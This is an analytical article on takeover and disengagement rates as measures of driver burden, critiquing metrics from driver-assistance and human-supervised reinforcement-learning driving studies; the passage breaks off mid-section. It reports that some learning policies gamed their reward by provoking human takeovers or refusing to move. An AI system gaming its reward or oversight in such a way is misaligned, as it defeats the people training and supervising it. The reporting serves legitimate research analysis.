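# Disengagement and takeover rates as measures of human burden in driver assistance

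## What takeovers, disengagements and workload are

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake themselves on some roads while the driver supervises, but sometimes the driver has to take back control. Engineers and safety researchers count how often this happens and often treat the result as a measure of how much the automation demands of the driver, or of how safe the car is. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all of the driving, on any road a human could manage).

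In one example from the standard (SAE International, 2021), a Level 2 system, which controls both steering and speed, is driving a car in stop-and-go traffic. A faulty brake caliper, the clamp that squeezes the brake disc, makes the car pull slightly to the left whenever the brakes come on. The driver sees the car leaving its lane and either corrects its position or turns the system off entirely.

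A *takeover* is a person's assumption of control, which in this episode begins when the driver turns the wheel to the right. A *disengagement* is the switch from automated to manual control, whoever causes it. A driver who steers back and turns the system off has done both, but a nudge of the wheel may not cause a disengagement, because some systems stay on through it. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, point out that a driver can press a pedal or turn the wheel while the assistance is still active, and that the system may switch off only afterwards, depending on its control logic. They find takeovers by searching the logs of real drives for the moment when the system's status changes from engaged to disengaged, with filters that remove flickers in the signal. This method counts one takeover if the driver switches the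 system off, but none if the driver corrects the same drift with a nudge and leaves the system on.

The driver was already watching the road and the car before the drift, but takeover counts don't include that work. *Human burden* includes everything the automation requires of the person supervising it, both watching and intervening. How much the person has to watch depends mainly on the level of automation.

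### Who watches and who responds

Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in whether the driver must watch the road and whether the driver must respond when the system cannot cope. The table lists these duties alongside the plain-language summaries in *Levels of Automation*, a chart from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system cannot cope | NHTSA's wording |
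|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver, at once | "You drive, you monitor." |
| 3 | The system | The person in the driver's seat, usually after a request | "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request." |
| 4 | The system | The system | "When engaged, system drives, you ride." |

SAE International calls Level 2 "partial driving automation" and uses "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed. NHTSA calls Level 2 "additional driver assistance". From here on, "driver assistance" means Level 2 and "conditional automation" means Level 3.

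Whether a person has to respond to the faulty caliper depends on the level of automation. In SAE International's Level 4 example, the system recognises that the car is pulling to the left, corrects its position and goes into a reduced "limp-home" mode until it can stop safely, without anyone on board having to act.

Conditional automation (Level 3) is harder to define. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but has to be "receptive". SAE International explains the difference by comparison with a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even though they weren't monitoring it. The person may look away, but must respond to a request from the system. They must also respond, even without a request, to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre that drags the car sideways. The definition leaves open whether the slight pull of a bad caliper would be obvious to someone watching a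 film.

SAE International's levels describe the role a system's design gives to the person, which may differ from what the person does. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops monitoring the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". "Level 2" on a data sheet is therefore evidence that someone had a duty to watch the road, but not that anyone did.

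Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, think this is a defect of the whole scheme of automation levels. Their background is in aviation and military automation, and they describe Level 2 as "leftover allocation", meaning that engineers automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to the human. The rest is largely monitoring, and they write that engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep this up for long periods. The paper is a fierce opinion piece, but a reader can accept its description of the driver's job without accepting its case against the levels.

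### How control comes back to the driver

A *takeover request* is a warning from the system that the driver must take control. SAE International's equivalent, the "request to intervene", applies only to Level 3. A driver assistance system may also sound warnings, but the driver must supervise it without waiting for a warning.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes how a driver takes over from conditional automation. When the car reaches a situation it wasn't designed to handle, such as a crash scene blocking the motorway, the system asks the driver to take over and may start to slow down. The *time budget* runs from this request until the system disengages. In that time the driver has to put down the phone or newspaper, work out what is going on and act. The *takeover time* runs from the request to the driver's first conscious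 input, which researchers generally define as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its range. Other researchers measure only until the driver's hands return to the wheel, which can happen before the driver understands the situation, so takeover times from two papers may measure different things.

*Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) models a Level 3 sequence in which the car brakes steadily to a standstill by itself if the driver fails to respond in time. In the model, a driver who does respond takes back control with below-normal performance, which then improves at a fixed rate until it is normal again.

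In the lane drift, by contrast, the driver took over without being asked. Drivers start such takeovers on their own judgement, which is their role when using driver assistance. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, a paper from 2024, notes that existing studies mostly deal with takeovers that the system initiates. A request gives experimenters a convenient point to start measuring from, which an unrequested takeover lacks. The reason for an unrequested takeover may also be alarming or routine. Wang and Zhou list turning, changing lanes and stopping at an intersection alongside reacting to a vehicle ahead, and in all of these cases the system's status changes from on to off.

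Such a takeover can make driving safer or less safe. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, observe that a driver who switches off a system that would have driven better loses a safety benefit, but that in another situation switching it off may prevent a crash.

Driver assistance systems sometimes shut themselves off. SAE International gives the example of a Level 1 steering system whose camera fails. A message appears on the dashboard at the same moment as the steering support ends, and the driver has to steer immediately. Nordhoff and De Winter, writing about Tesla's driver assistance, describe a system that disengages when sensors on the steering wheel indicate that the driver is not attentive enough. Counting such a disengagement as an automation failure would misstate its cause, since the car may have been driving perfectly well at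 the time.

Definitions of disengagement differ in scope. Xu and colleagues count only cases where the driver or a *safety driver* (a trained person who supervises a test vehicle) must step in because of a technical fault or for safety. A broader definition counts any switch from automated to manual control, whatever the cause, so it also includes a driver who turns the system off to enjoy driving a scenic road.

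A *missed takeover* is a situation in which the human needed to intervene but did not, or did so too late. A log of takeovers may have no entry for it.

### Workload and how researchers measure it

*Workload* is the mental and physical effort that a task demands of a person. Canellas and Haga describe the workload of someone supervising automation as excessively low while everything runs normally, with spikes when something goes wrong. Researchers usually measure workload in one of three ways, which differ in how they capture these changes.

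The simplest way to measure workload is to ask the driver. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, developed at NASA in the 1980s for pilots and other operators. After the drive, the person rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. The researcher combines the ratings into one score, either as a plain average or with weights that reflect which of the six mattered most to that person. The questionnaire measures how demanding the drive felt, and frustration in particular is hard to measure any other way. But it relies on memory, and the score usually covers the whole drive, so it doesn't separate a brief frightening moment from the dull minutes around it.

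Researchers can record physiological signals continuously and line up the recording with the moment the car began to leave its lane. Heart rate, the variation between heartbeats, the skin's electrical conductance, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain all tend to change with mental effort, but they also change for other reasons. Pupils widen when the car enters a tunnel, and fright or coffee speeds up the heart as readily as concentration does. These signals measure bodily arousal, from which the researcher has to infer effort, usually by comparison with the same person at rest.

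The remaining method measures a person's spare capacity by how well they do a second task. Every few seconds, a small light comes on or a buzzer on the shoulder vibrates, and the person presses a button. Slow or missed presses suggest that driving or supervising is using up attention. The second task also adds work, which is a drawback if the aim is to observe ordinary supervision.

Workload measures can mislead in driver assistance because a driver who has stopped watching the road has attention to spare. That driver may do very well on the button-pressing task, have a low heart rate and report an easy drive. A low workload reading can mean either that the system requires little of the driver or that the driver is giving it less attention than it requires. Researchers need a separate check on where the driver was looking to tell these apart.

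### Why engineers count takeovers instead

All of these measurements require volunteers and their time, and some require electrodes. A takeover count requires a log. The recordings that Wang and Zhou analyse already contain the assistance system's status together with the driver's pedal and steering inputs, with some signals arriving up to a hundred times a second, so software can find the candidate events without anyone in the car filling in a form. (Wang and Zhou did then review thousands of them by eye, to separate out the turns and lane changes, so a *good* count is less cheap than a raw one.)

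Takeovers are also far more common than crashes. Xu and colleagues cite research that found an average of one crash for every 178 disengagements. They also counted over 160,000 disengagements and somewhat more than 100 accidents in the reports that California requires from companies testing automated vehicles, which is far more disengagements per crash. The ratio must vary a great deal with the system, the roads and the definitions used.

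At the lower figure, a test programme long enough to produce 4 crashes would produce about 700 disengagements. If these events occur independently, chance alone typically moves a count by about its square root, which is 2 for the crashes (half the total) and about 27 for the disengagements (4%). An engineer could wait years for enough crashes to judge whether a software update made a difference, but might see some change in disengagements within weeks, which helps explain why people use them.

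It is less clear what takeovers and disengagements show about human burden. Interpretations rest mainly on two inferences, the first being that fewer takeovers mean less burden. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) makes this inference in a study of simulated cars under attack, where an adversary tampers with the controls or the sensors. The paper reports a *disengagement rate under attack*, the share of attacked test drives in which a human takes over. It treats a lower rate, alongside more completed drives and fewer successful attacks, as a sign of "lowering operator burden", but leaves the evaluation of workload to future work. It also reports a *disturbance rate*, the share of control steps in which the car's acceleration exceeds a set limit, which measures the smoothness of the ride.

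This inference is partly sound, because a takeover briefly and sharply raises the driver's workload, so a drive with fewer takeovers is easier in that respect. But it also assumes that the rest of the burden stays the same or shrinks. If a system that used to need ten corrections an hour now needs one, the driver still has to watch for the full hour and may find it harder to stay alert for that one correction.

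The second inference, that fewer takeovers mean a safer car, depends on people stepping in whenever they need to. It has a sensible basis, since many takeovers happen when the automation is failing or about to fail, and Xu and colleagues note that many accidents with automated vehicles on public roads are related to disengagement. But suppose the driver in the queue is reading a message when the faulty caliper pulls the car to the left. Nobody touches the wheel, and the system stays on while the car crosses the lane line. The log for that drive contains no takeover, but would have contained one if the driver had looked up and switched the system off.

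## How the rates are calculated and what they leave out

A takeover rate is the number of takeovers divided by *exposure*, the miles, hours or test drives in which they happened. Exposure matters because five disengagements could have happened in 10 miles or in 10,000, as Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*. The table lists the rates that recur in research on supervised and attacked cars.

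| Measure | Calculation | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements per mile | disengagements ÷ automated miles | events per mile, or per 1,000 miles |
| Disengagements per hour | disengagements ÷ automated hours | events per hour |
| Share of time under human control | seconds of manual driving after takeovers ÷ all seconds driven | percentage |
| Disengagement rate under attack (DRA) | attacked drives with at least one takeover ÷ all attacked drives | share from 0 to 1 |
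| Attack success rate (ASR) | attacked drives that end in a collision or off the road ÷ all attacked drives | share from 0 to 1 |
| Disturbance rate (DR) | control steps with acceleration beyond a limit ÷ all control steps | share from 0 to 1 |

### Miles, hours and situations

Multiplying a rate per mile by the car's average speed gives a rate per hour. A car that disengages once every 100 miles does so 0.65 times an hour at 65 mph on a motorway, but 0.15 times an hour at 15 mph in town. People supervise by the hour, so the hourly figure is the better guide to burden. The test reports that California requires give miles, however, and *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) uses them to calculate about 0.1 events per thousand miles for each of the robotaxi developers Waymo and Cruise.

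The choice of denominator can also change how large the human's share of the driving looks. In 2019 Paz and colleagues ran a small electric vehicle that delivered mail around the San Diego campus of the University of California, with a safety driver watching throughout. On average it drove itself for 380 metres, or 106.3 seconds, between interventions, which is 4.2 interventions per mile or 34 per hour. The average intervention lasted 12.5 seconds and covered 23 metres. The safety driver was therefore in control for 12.5 of every 118.8 seconds, or 10.5% of the time, but only 5.6% of the distance, because the vehicle moved at about half its usual speed under human control.

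When the students came back in the autumn and the paths filled up, interventions per mile rose by 46% compared with the summer, interventions per hour by 35%, and the share of time under human control by 19% (from 10.1% to 12.0%). All three figures are for the same vehicle and safety driver.

The type of road affects the rate, as traffic does. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) predicts fewer disengagements on controlled-access highways than on crowded city streets, so a company could lower its rate per mile by moving its tests to the highway. Paz and colleagues recommend separate figures for each type of road. Even between their two short mail routes, the share of alleys and walkways without marked lanes varied from 22% to 58%.

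Wang and Zhou calculate a rate per episode instead. They identify 1,887 episodes in which a car with driver assistance began closing on the vehicle ahead and the driver had given no input for three seconds, then follow each for up to three more seconds. The system disengaged in 308 of them, or 16%. Heavy traffic tends to raise an hourly rate because it produces more of these episodes per hour, but it doesn't necessarily raise the rate per episode.

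The term "takeover rate" does not specify a denominator. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) train a simulated car while a person watches and takes over when it does something dangerous. Their "takeover rate" is the proportion of control steps in which the human is driving, so it is a share of time. The human drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 training steps, about 28%. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) build on this method and report 7,759 steps of human driving, which they also call "interventions". At ten steps a second, one ten-second takeover would count as a hundred interventions.

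### Takeovers in attacked drives

DRA's denominator is the number of whole test drives. Wasif and colleagues cap each simulated drive at 1,000 control steps, which is 100 seconds at ten steps a second. Attacks come in 5-second bursts, one every 30 seconds, so a full-length drive has room for three or four. One kind of attack adds a false offset to the steering or acceleration commands, up to half of their full range. The other makes a phantom object appear to the car's laser sensor 4 metres ahead. DRA counts a drive once whether the human steps in during one burst or all of them.

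Suppose a system is attacked on 100 drives of 100 seconds each and its DRA is 0.37. Wasif and colleagues report that figure for their own system when the attacker tampers with its commands. The 37 drives with a takeover could be very different for the driver.

| | One 2-second takeover in each of the 37 drives | Three 10-second takeovers in each of the 37 drives |
|---|---|---|
| DRA | 0.37 | 0.37 |
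| Number of takeovers | 37 | 111 |
| Takeovers per hour | 13.3 | 40.0 |
| Seconds under human control | 74 | 1,110 |
| Share of time under human control | 0.74% | 11.1% |

The human drives fifteen times as long in the right-hand column. DRA can even rank a system as worse when it needs less human driving. A system with a DRA of 0.74 and a single 2-second takeover in each of those drives would need 148 seconds of human driving, compared with 1,110 seconds for the system with a DRA of 0.37.

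ASR and DRA have the same denominator, but a crash affects both because it ends the drive, and the human can no longer take over. If a car leaves the road in the first burst, before anyone has reacted, ASR rises and DRA gains no takeover. A lower DRA, taken alone, could therefore mean either that the system performs better or that it crashes sooner.

The published figures don't fit the published definitions. A drive can't both end in a collision and reach its destination without one, so the success rate and ASR should add up to at most 1. For the system of Li and colleagues under the command attack, Wasif and colleagues report a success rate of 0.58 and an ASR of 0.75, which add up to 1.33. Elsewhere they call an attack successful only if the crash comes within 3 seconds after a burst, but that narrower test would lower ASR. The two figures must come from different drives, or from a definition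 that the paper doesn't give.

### Two versions of the disturbance rate

Huang and colleagues designed their disturbance measure to reflect the automated car's effect on the traffic behind it. Five simulated human-driven vehicles follow the car and have to brake when it brakes abruptly. The simulator flags a disturbance when the car's acceleration passes a threshold, set at −5 metres per second squared. Braking that hard would stop a car from 50 km/h in under three seconds. The paper gives no formula for the disturbance rate, but its numbers are consistent with the share of control steps flagged as disturbances. The human expert caused three disturbances in about 49,000 steps, and the results table lists the expert's rate as 0.

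During training, the car also pays a *disturbance cost* based on a forecast of how the average speed of the following vehicles will change over the next ten seconds:

disturbance cost = 1 − exp(−(forecast speed − current speed))

With this sign, a forecast slowdown of 1 metre per second gives a cost of −1.72, which would reward the car for slowing the traffic. The surrounding text describes a penalty, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

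Wasif and colleagues use a comfort bound as the limit. They don't state its value, but their car's commands only go down to −4, so it can hardly be the −5 used by Huang and colleagues. Yet the two papers report almost exactly the same disturbance rates for the older systems, so Wasif and colleagues' table probably compares rates measured against two different limits. Huang and colleagues also give two disturbance rates for their own system, 0.0023 in one table and 0.023 in another. Over a 100-second drive, the first would mean about a quarter of a second beyond the limit, and the second more than two seconds.

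Both versions of the rate use only the car's motion and include no observation of the human. Huang and colleagues ran their test drives with nobody supervising, so the disturbance rates from those drives cannot measure a supervisor's burden. Even with a driver on board, the rate can miss the driver's work. The car with the faulty brake caliper drifts so gently that the driver could correct it twenty times without passing the limit.

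A good takeover can make the disturbance rate worse. A driver who brakes at 6 metres per second squared for two seconds to avoid a pedestrian the system has missed adds 20 disturbed steps to the log, while a driver who fails to brake adds none before the impact. In a drive of 1,000 steps, those 20 steps amount to a disturbance rate of 0.02.

### Fuller measures of burden

Li and colleagues include a penalty for human effort in training, and Huang and colleagues adopt it under the name *takeover cost*. It compares the action the car was about to take with the one the human took instead:

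takeover cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two actions

The formula treats each action as an arrow, with steering along one axis and acceleration along the other. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The arrows' lengths don't matter, so if the car brakes gently and the human brakes hard, the cost is 0. The cost applies only at the first step of a takeover, so two seconds of human driving add as much as two minutes. Huang and colleagues say that minimising this cost reduces the human's "cognitive load". This is a reasonable hope, but the formula uses only the human's steering and pedal inputs at a single moment.

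Work on robots that share control with a person has produced broader measures. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, study a robot that learns a task by asking a human to take over when it expects to get something wrong. They define the *supervisor burden* as

B = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches of control in either direction, D is the number of actions the human carries out, and L is the time one switch costs, in units of one action. L covers dropping the previous task, getting hold of the controls and working out what is going on. If the supervisor takes over 10 times for 2 actions each, the burden is 20L + 20. If she takes over twice for 10 actions each, it is only 4L + 20, although she has done the same amount of work with her hands.

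Hoque and colleagues compared two rules for handing over control while a robot arm smoothed and folded cloth. Under the older rule, SafeDAgger, the robot takes back control as soon as it predicts that its next action would be close enough to the human's. Under LazyDAgger, it waits until its proposed action matches the human's more closely, so each intervention lasts longer. The totals below are for ten attempts with each rule. The last two columns apply the formula with L at 0 and at 5.

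| Rule | Successes | Switches of control | Human actions | Burden if L = 0 | Burden if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 | 34 | 299 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 | 43 | 148 |

SafeDAgger ranks better by number of human actions, and LazyDAgger by number of switches. Under the formula, the ranking depends on L and changes at L = 0.28, so LazyDAgger has the lower burden whenever a switch takes at least as long as an action. But Hoque and colleagues did not measure L. They calculated burden as time, without using questionnaires or physiological readings.

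The formula can be applied to the 100 attacked drives, with D in seconds. If each switch adds 5 seconds to the driver's burden (an assumption for illustration), the 37 short takeovers total 444 seconds and the 111 long ones 2,220. The gap shrinks from fifteenfold to fivefold because even a 2-second takeover involves two switches.

Two assumptions in *LazyDAgger* don't hold in a car. One is that the task can pause while the human gets ready, which works for a robot folding cloth but not for a car on a motorway. The other is that the time between interventions adds no burden, since Hoque and colleagues want the supervisor to be free for other work until the robot asks for help. A driver using driver assistance has to watch the road for all of that time.

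Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with the watching. Their basic quantity is *neglect tolerance* (NT), the time for which a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Set against it is *interaction effort* (IE), roughly the time it takes to deal with the robot when it needs attention. From these they derive three measures:

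robot attention demand = IE ÷ (IE + NT)

free time = 1 − robot attention demand

fan-out = 1 ÷ robot attention demand

*Fan-out* is the number of such robots one person could run at once. A robot that needs 10 seconds of instruction and then works alone for 90 has an attention demand of 0.1, leaves its operator free 90% of the time and allows a fan-out of 10. Later research focused mainly on this. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use neglect tolerance to work out how an operator can spend the free time on other tasks or other robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculate fan-out from how long each robot stays active and how long each interaction takes.

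Olsen and Goodrich put the attention demand of ordinary driving close to 1, because a driver cannot ignore a moving car for long. The same should hold for driver assistance, because the driver cannot know when the system will need a correction.

The time between takeovers is a poor stand-in for neglect tolerance, as the mail vehicle shows. On each trip, a safety driver watched continuously while a colleague took notes and monitored the system. Yet with 106 seconds between interventions and 12.5 seconds for each one, the vehicle's attention demand is 0.105 and its fan-out is 9.5, which would mean that one person could look after nine of these vehicles on a busy campus.

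Interaction effort is hard to observe, because Olsen and Goodrich think that most of it is mental. They divide it into choosing which robot or task to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what to do, and expressing the plan through the controls. A takeover log records only the last of these. Their way round the problem is to use performance on a second task as an indication of free time. Interaction effort then follows from the formulas above:

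IE = NT × (1 − free time) ÷ free time

They warn that measured neglect tolerance depends on the user's trust as well as on the robot. A user who doesn't trust a robot steps in sooner, which lowers the measurement even though the robot is the same. They also note that a designer can raise neglect tolerance just by making the robot slower. Slowing a car could similarly lower its hourly takeover rate, since it would meet fewer junctions and obstacles per hour.

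### Needed, unneeded and missed takeovers

Suppose a car with driver assistance meets 1,000 situations, and in 50 of them it will do something dangerous unless the driver steps in. Drivers make some of the takeovers that are needed, and they also make some that are not. Therefore:

takeovers = needed takeovers made + unneeded takeovers

missed takeovers = situations that needed one − needed takeovers made

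Combining the two gives

missed takeovers = situations that needed one − takeovers + unneeded takeovers

A log records the number of takeovers, but the other two quantities on the right are usually unknown. Suppose 50 of 1,000 situations are dangerous and need a takeover. One driver might make 48 needed takeovers and 12 unneeded ones, while another makes 30 of each. Both logs show 60 takeovers, a rate of 6%, but the first driver has missed 2 dangerous situations and the second has missed 20. With the same totals, the number missed could be anything from 0 to 50.

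The same arithmetic applies when a rate falls. In each of the last three rows below, the accurate driver's total drops from 60 to 48.

| What changed | Situations that needed a takeover | Needed takeovers made | Unneeded takeovers | Total takeovers | Missed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 48 | 12 | 60 | 2 |
| The software improved | 37 | 36 | 12 | 48 | 1 |
| The driver stopped making unneeded takeovers | 50 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 2 |
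| The driver paid less attention | 50 | 36 | 12 | 48 | 14 |

The rate falls by a fifth in every case, while the danger falls, stays the same or rises sevenfold. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that disengagements may become rarer as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system hasn't changed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept forecasts of disengagements per mile as a planning tool but reject them as a basis for safety claims. The forecasts they discuss extend the past trend with models that software engineers use to predict how failures will become rarer.

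Some researchers try to separate needed from unneeded takeovers after the event. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) starts from the broad definition of disengagement and uses simulation to estimate what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The paper reports the disengagements that would have led to contact with another road user, along with every actual contact, over 6.1 million miles. Together these come fairly close to a count of the situations that needed a takeover, at least where the danger was a collision. The estimate depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave, and it leaves out near misses where someone else prevented a collision by swerving or braking.

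*DRARL* (2025) describes software that looks for the cause of each disengagement by finding the object responsible and the moment when its behaviour became unusual, such as when a pedestrian suddenly speeds up. In a test on 2,400 video frames from "casual" disengagements, which had no such object, it classified 92.5% correctly. That rose to 99.7% when the software considered only objects within 20 metres. This sorting can remove unneeded takeovers from a count, but it covers only disengagements that happened, so it cannot find takeovers that were needed but never made.

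Huang and colleagues make the missed takeover an explicit part of their mathematics. They prove an upper limit on the expected danger during training, with later steps counting for less:

danger ≤ [ε + κ + γεK ÷ (1 − γ)] ÷ (1 − γ)

κ (kappa) is the maximum probability, at each step, that the car does something unsafe and the human fails to take over. The human's chance of doing something unsafe after a takeover is at most ε (epsilon), and K measures how wide a range of actions the human tolerates. The discount factor γ (gamma) is 0.99 in the experiments. The theorem as printed has ε squared in the last term, but the steps of the proof give ε. If the human never errs after taking over, the theorem's limit at this γ is 100κ, so a κ of one in a thousand gives a limit of 0.1.

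The number of takeovers affects this formula only indirectly, through K, which Huang and colleagues say will increase when the human takes over less. A larger K loosens the limit, so their theorem gives a weaker guarantee when takeovers fall because the human has become more tolerant. They assume that κ is small for an expert but don't measure it.

### From attacked drives to all drives

DRA describes only drives in which an attack takes place. To find how often drivers have to take over in general, one also needs the share of drives that attackers target (*a*) and the share of ordinary drives with a takeover (*q*):

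share of all drives with a takeover = *a* × DRA + (1 − *a*) × *q*

Suppose attackers target one drive in 1,000, and drivers take over in 5% of ordinary drives. Halving DRA from 0.74 to 0.37 then lowers the share of all drives with a takeover from 5.07% to 5.03%. If attackers targeted half of all drives, the same improvement would lower it from 39.5% to 21%. The benefit to the driver depends almost entirely on *a*, the share of drives attacked, which a simulation cannot measure because the experimenter chooses it.

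Rare attacks also make *q* more important. In the one-in-1,000 example, one extra takeover in every 2,700 ordinary drives would cancel the whole benefit, and a defence against attacks could plausibly cause that many. The defence Wasif and colleagues propose changes the car's steering, braking or speed when a risk score passes a threshold. The score depends partly on how soon the car would hit the nearest object, and that time can become alarmingly short in normal traffic too. A driver who feels the car brake for no visible reason may well take over. The defence might equally prevent takeovers in ordinary drives by smoothing out the car's own mistakes. The paper's results table for drives without attacks gives success, safety violations and disturbance, but no takeover rate.

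The same weighting applies to seconds of manual driving. The long takeovers in the earlier example average 11.1 seconds per attacked drive. If attackers target one drive in 1,000, these takeovers add an average of about a hundredth of a second of manual driving per 100-second drive.

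## Simulation tests of driving policies supervised by a human

The takeover cost, the disturbance rate and DRA come from research on three systems that learned to drive in a simulator under a person's supervision. Li and colleagues built the earliest, HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), in 2022. Huang and colleagues extended it into HAIM-DRL, which is also designed to avoid holding up the traffic behind. Wasif and colleagues then compared both with their own system, RAIL, which adjusts the car's commands when it detects a likely attack or hazard. Each system trains a *driving policy*, a program that turns sensor readings into steering and acceleration several times a second.

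### How HACO learns from takeovers

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and collects points according to a formula its designers wrote in advance. Li and colleagues relied on a person instead of this formula. The person sat at a steering wheel and pedals and watched the policy drive along simulated roads with moving traffic, cones and warning triangles. When a crash looked likely, the person pressed a paddle beside the wheel and drove until the danger had passed.

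Each takeover gives the software both the action the car was about to take and the one the human took instead. Training raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers that of the car's action. Most moments have no such pair because nobody intervened, but the estimates spread backwards in time, so an action that leads to a highly valued situation also gains value. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimated values.

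On its own, this rule teaches the car to cause takeovers. It assigns high values to human driving, so the policy scores best when the human is at the wheel. Li and colleagues tried a version with no penalty for takeovers, and the car drove straight at the edge of the road, which forced the human to step in. When it later drove without a supervisor, it never reached its destination. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. In a preliminary experiment, they gave the policy a point for every human action, and it scored best by misbehaving all the time, which kept the human in control.

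HACO therefore trains the policy to keep the estimated total of future takeover costs low, with later costs counting less. The cost applies only at the first step of a takeover because Li and colleagues think the car's action at that moment prompted the human to intervene. For the rest of the takeover, the human is driving and the car's proposed actions have no effect, so applying the cost at every step would mostly penalise the length of the takeover.

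Even the first step of a takeover can be the wrong one to penalise, because people react with a delay. Suppose the car drifts left and starts to correct itself just as the human grabs the wheel and steers right. A fixed penalty for every takeover would punish the car's correction. The takeover cost is close to 0 here, because both are steering the same way.

Li and colleagues checked these choices by changing one at a time and testing the resulting cars without a supervisor.

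| Training method | Drives that reached the destination | Collisions per drive | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO as designed | 83% | 0.79 | Drove cautiously |
| Human took over less often, for longer each time | 40% | 0.87 | Failed more often |
| Fixed penalty for each takeover | 0% | 0.42 | Stayed at the starting point |
| No penalty for takeovers | 0% | 1.07 | Drove towards the edge of the road |

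The car with the fixed penalty didn't move, so it had the fewest collisions of the four and would hardly ever have needed a takeover. It would have looked excellent under either of the usual interpretations of a takeover count.

The run with less frequent takeovers is a reason for caution about takeover counts made during training. Nobody supervised the test drives, so there is no takeover count for them, but a car that fails in six drives out of ten would presumably need far more help than one that fails in fewer than two. More takeovers in training can therefore mean fewer later. Li and colleagues did this run only once, and it changed both the number of takeovers and their length, so it's unclear which mattered.

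Fewer takeovers can still mean more work for the human if each one lasts longer. *AURA* (2026), a study of robots that share control with a person in city streets, simulates takeovers of different lengths. For one navigation policy, as takeovers got longer, their frequency fell from 0.978 to 0.207, but the share of time under human control rose from about 20% to 61%.

HACO's training took about 50 minutes. The human expert drove for roughly 14 of them and watched for the rest. About 30 collisions happened during the session, or about one every 100 seconds, even though the expert had both hands on the wheel throughout. Some presumably happened because the expert took over too late or not at all.

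Li and colleagues compare those 30 collisions with nearly 2,800 for a method that learned without a supervisor, and describe the difference as two orders of magnitude. But the unsupervised method trained for a million steps and HACO for only 30,000, which accounts for most of the difference. Supervision reduced the collision rate by a factor of about three, from 2.8 to 1.0 per thousand steps.

### HAIM-DRL and its single expert

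Huang and colleagues kept most of HACO's training method and added the disturbance cost. The only supervisor was a driver with seven years' experience and licences from both China and the United States, who drove for 7,759 of the 30,000 training steps, or 26%. Tested alone on new roads, the car reached its destination in 85% of drives and had 0.76 collisions per drive, almost the same as HACO's results.

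When Huang and colleagues trained HACO themselves, the human drove for 8,369 steps, 610 more than with HAIM-DRL. They attribute the difference to HAIM-DRL learning from both the supervisor and the surrounding traffic. Each total is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of about 460 steps, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It is also only about a minute of driving. Training HAIM-DRL took roughly 65 minutes, compared with the 50 that Li and colleagues report for HACO. A different computer may explain the extra 15 minutes, but the supervisor still had to keep watching during that time.

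Huang and colleagues didn't measure workload by questionnaire, physiology or a second task, so they had no independent check on their view that a lower takeover cost means a lower cognitive load. The takeover count also depends on when one expert judged a situation dangerous. An expert who expects the newer system to drive better may wait longer before stepping in, and the paper doesn't report whether the expert knew which system was driving.

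They also repeated HACO's experiment with less frequent takeovers. The success rate was again 0.397, and the other results were nearly identical. Two runs with different human supervisors would rarely agree so closely, so this repetition adds little independent support.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, had already tested a similar method with 40 participants, who needed no special skill, instead of a single expert. Their software learns from a human action only where it estimates that the action was better than the car's own. They describe long periods of supervision as exhausting.

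The successor to HAIM-DRL, described in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024), also allows for a tired or distracted human. It compares the human's action with one from a standard traffic model, and the car carries out whichever has the higher estimated value, so a takeover doesn't always put the human in control. The paper presents fewer interventions as a lighter load, but the fatigue it describes comes from prolonged interaction, and a supervisor who rarely intervenes can still spend a long session watching.

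### Takeovers and felt stress

Peng and colleagues, a group that includes all three of HACO's creators, did ask supervisors to rate their stress. Five students with driving licences and video game experience trained cars with four methods and rated each from 1 to 5, where 5 meant most relaxed. The methods were HACO, the group's new method PVP, and two older ones, IWR and HG-DAgger, which learn by imitating the human's corrections.

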